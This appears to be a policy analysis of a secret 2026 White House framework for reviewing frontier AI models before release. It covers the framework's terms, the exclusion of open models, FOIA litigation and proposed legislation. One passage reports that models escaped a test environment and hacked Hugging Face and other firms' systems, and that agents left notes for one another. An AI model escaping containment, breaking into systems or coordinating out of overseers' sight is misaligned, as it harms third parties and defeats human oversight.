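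On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The next day officials went through it with companies in Washington. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, since Axios reported more than one meeting that day.

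The text was probably final, although Forlini described it as a draft. In October the government identified the framework as a document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Companies had sent back changes to an earlier version, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final one. Axios wrote that even the companies in the process were "essentially relying on memory".

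### What the framework contains

The framework is seven pages long. People briefed on it described its terms to Axios, which reported in September that the framework had no process for public incident reports.

| Subject | Reported term | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
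| Government access | Up to 30 days before release | Whether the period ends at release to partners, as in the order, or to the public |
| Version to submit | As close to public release as possible | How finished a model must be |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which officials, and who decides if they disagree |
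| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |
| Incidents | No process for companies to report them publicly | What companies must tell the government privately |

The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's, which depends only on hacking ability. The reported phrase "national security risks" is broader and could cover a closed model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons. The definition is also narrower in one respect, because the framework is limited to closed models and so excludes an open model however good it is at hacking.

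The NSA's classified benchmark could make the definition more precise, but a month after the briefing companies still seemed to be guessing which models it covered. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one. That is clear enough for OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials obviously want to see their best models. A start-up with a closed model slightly behind theirs can't tell whether to allow a month for a review. If it wasn't invited to the briefing, it also doesn't know how the government would protect its model.

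Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that uses an unreleased model to write its software might have to stop for up to a month, a large demand for a voluntary scheme. But the order had called for protection against insider risk while the government has a model, so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

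Officials had good reason to ask for nearly finished models, because tests of an early version may reveal little about the model customers will get. But by the time a model is nearly finished, its developer may have been using it internally for months.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other companies' systems.

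A review in the last 30 days before release would not have prevented an incident that began during earlier testing. The framework reportedly does not require companies to report such incidents publicly. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

### Why open models are left out

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Nobody can recall the model after that, so a check before release is more valuable than it is for a closed model. But the framework excludes open models, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models later.

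The exclusion makes sense for Chinese developers, whose best models are often open. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. A voluntary system works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. The Commerce Department could restrict Chinese models in other ways, such as adding their makers to its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions.

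That does not explain leaving out American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Lobbying may also have played a part. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before, but there is no report that Huang asked for the exclusion.

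Developers of open models were unsure whether it helped them. They avoid the delay and the paperwork, but Nolan reported that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

### Whether officials still approve customers

In August it was unclear who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond.

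The best evidence comes from Protect Democracy's lawsuit. On 7 August the nonprofit asked four agencies for records showing the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records it had found but supplied an index describing each one.

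According to Bot Mutiny's account of the index, 28 of the records were notices to AI labs about which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. Twenty-seven were emails and one was a letter from the Commerce Department. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The government justified withholding them partly on the grounds that the names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received "for national security purposes".

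This helps to establish which office handled the customers' names, which press reports in June left unclear. The earliest record is from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, the same day that Altman told staff the government was approving customers. It probably concerns GPT-5.6, though the index does not identify the models. If so, OpenAI's list went to ONCD. The Commerce letter may well be the one Lutnick sent Anthropic on 26 June with a list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5.

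The records also suggest that government approval of early customers continued after the GPT-5.6 preview ended. The records average one every three days over 12 weeks and continue for almost seven weeks after the framework was due. But one email could clear a single company or 50, so it is unclear whether officials still considered each customer separately.

The index also weakens the White House's claim in July that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

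Oddly, the index refers to a "covered model" as early as June, when the framework did not exist and nobody had announced that any model met the threshold. ONCD may have applied the term later, or officials may have been treating models as covered before they agreed on a definition.

### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest known case of a review after the framework was complete. Altman told Axios on 2 September that the administration had reviewed it. He said the process was voluntary but "we of course did it", and called it productive. He was speaking at a Group of 20 meeting where Lutnick had interviewed him on stage, so he was unlikely to complain there. Still, his tone had changed since June, when he publicly objected to the government "picking the customers".

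OpenAI released Astra the next day to a limited number of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, but keep the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
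|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating for hacking ability | High | Critical |
| Voluntary framework | Unfinished | Complete |
| First users | About 20 organisations | Organisations in Daybreak Access |
| Reported reason for delay | The government's request | OpenAI's own decision to add safety tests |
| Wider release | After 13 days | Planned for "the coming days" |
| Government role in choosing first users | Feedback on OpenAI's list, with some exclusions | Not confirmed |

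OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet planned a shorter wait between the first customers and everyone else. The shorter wait does not mean the government was more relaxed, since officials may have had Astra for up to 30 days before any customer did. OpenAI had also already slowed the release after concluding that the model could reach the Critical level, and it kept Astra's most dangerous abilities out of the wider release.

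Officials may have approved Astra's first users as well. CNBC had reported in July that Daybreak's list would need approval, and ONCD's records cover the period before and after Astra's release. But Altman did not mention customer approvals in his published remarks. He also did not say how long the review took, which agencies conducted it or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Less is known about other companies. Google gave the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before the framework was complete, so the framework did not govern that review. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced model updates in the week Astra came out, but there is no confirmation like Altman's for any of them. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials earlier access to major models, so officials probably reviewed its later ones. There are no reports of the administration publicly holding back another model as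 it did GPT-5.6.

### The dispute over secrecy

Groups that otherwise disagree about regulating AI objected to the decision not to publish the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts but argued that it had to disclose the framework's standards, structure and operation.

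They were concerned partly about competition, because a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and give them more influence over the rules. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. Secrecy could also undermine the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about.

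Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Biden's order, unlike the framework, was public. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the world's most important technology.

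Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a Cato Institute essay, that outside evaluation is useful partly because it gives the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. It cannot do this if the public cannot see the criteria, the evaluators' qualifications or the results. People may then suspect favouritism when a model passes and retaliation when one does not. Londoño also asks whether a company would still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had cleared its model.

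This criticism is persuasive about public trust, but a secret review can still do some good. If CAISI finds a way past a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it before release, users are safer even if they never hear about it. However, outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a cursory one.

The administration at first gave few reasons for keeping the framework secret. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them. The Daily Signal reported two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Semafor reported that officials planned to promote the unpublished framework at a public event in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

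National security is a good reason to hide the test questions but a much weaker reason to hide who carries out a review or how a company applies for one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute drew this distinction, saying there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The argument that the document is evolving is even weaker, because the government could publish each new version.

By mid-September Protect Democracy had received 132 pages of records. It shared them with the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". In its October letter, ONCD cited four exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act as formal grounds for withholding the framework and the lists of partners.

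- **Exemption 1** protects classified national security information. ONCD applied it to the framework, although the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified. Officials may have classified the framework later.
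- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law keeps secret. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share details of cyber threats with the government. It is not obvious how a set of review procedures falls under that law.
- **Exemption 4** protects confidential business information, which could well include customer lists. ONCD did not use it for the framework itself.
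- **Exemption 5** protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It generally covers discussions before a decision more than the decision itself, and the White House had called the framework complete. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had filed his own request in August, arguing that final agency decisions were "textbook public records".

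Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. ONCD pointed to a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which included discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld that draft too. Nothing in the index therefore indicates that the framework rests on a particular statute, which is consistent with the framework being voluntary.

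Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. The index also suggests that the text had changed little, if at all, since the summer. ONCD identified the 31 July version as the framework and listed no later one.

### Proposed replacements in Congress

Representative Trahan, who had objected in June to political appointees choosing OpenAI's customers, co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan told Fortune that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would considerably change the present system, in which the NSA's director sets a secret threshold and a White House office handles the lists of early users.

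A statute that moved the work to a civilian agency would also need to set a standard for intervening and give companies a way to challenge a decision. The move alone would not make decisions fair or predictable. CAISI is already part of a civilian department, and the White House still told it to stop publishing its reviews.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to do this before stopping a release, whereas Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline first and negotiate afterwards. Safety advocates thought the proposal was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

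GPT-5.6 would probably have passed that test. UK AISI found that Sol could take over small, weakly defended networks, which is serious but short of an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI could then have opened the model to everyone on 26 June, unless officials had persuaded it to wait. A high standard for formal orders might make informal requests more common, because officials who expected to lose in court could still ask a company for a delay or a list of its customers.
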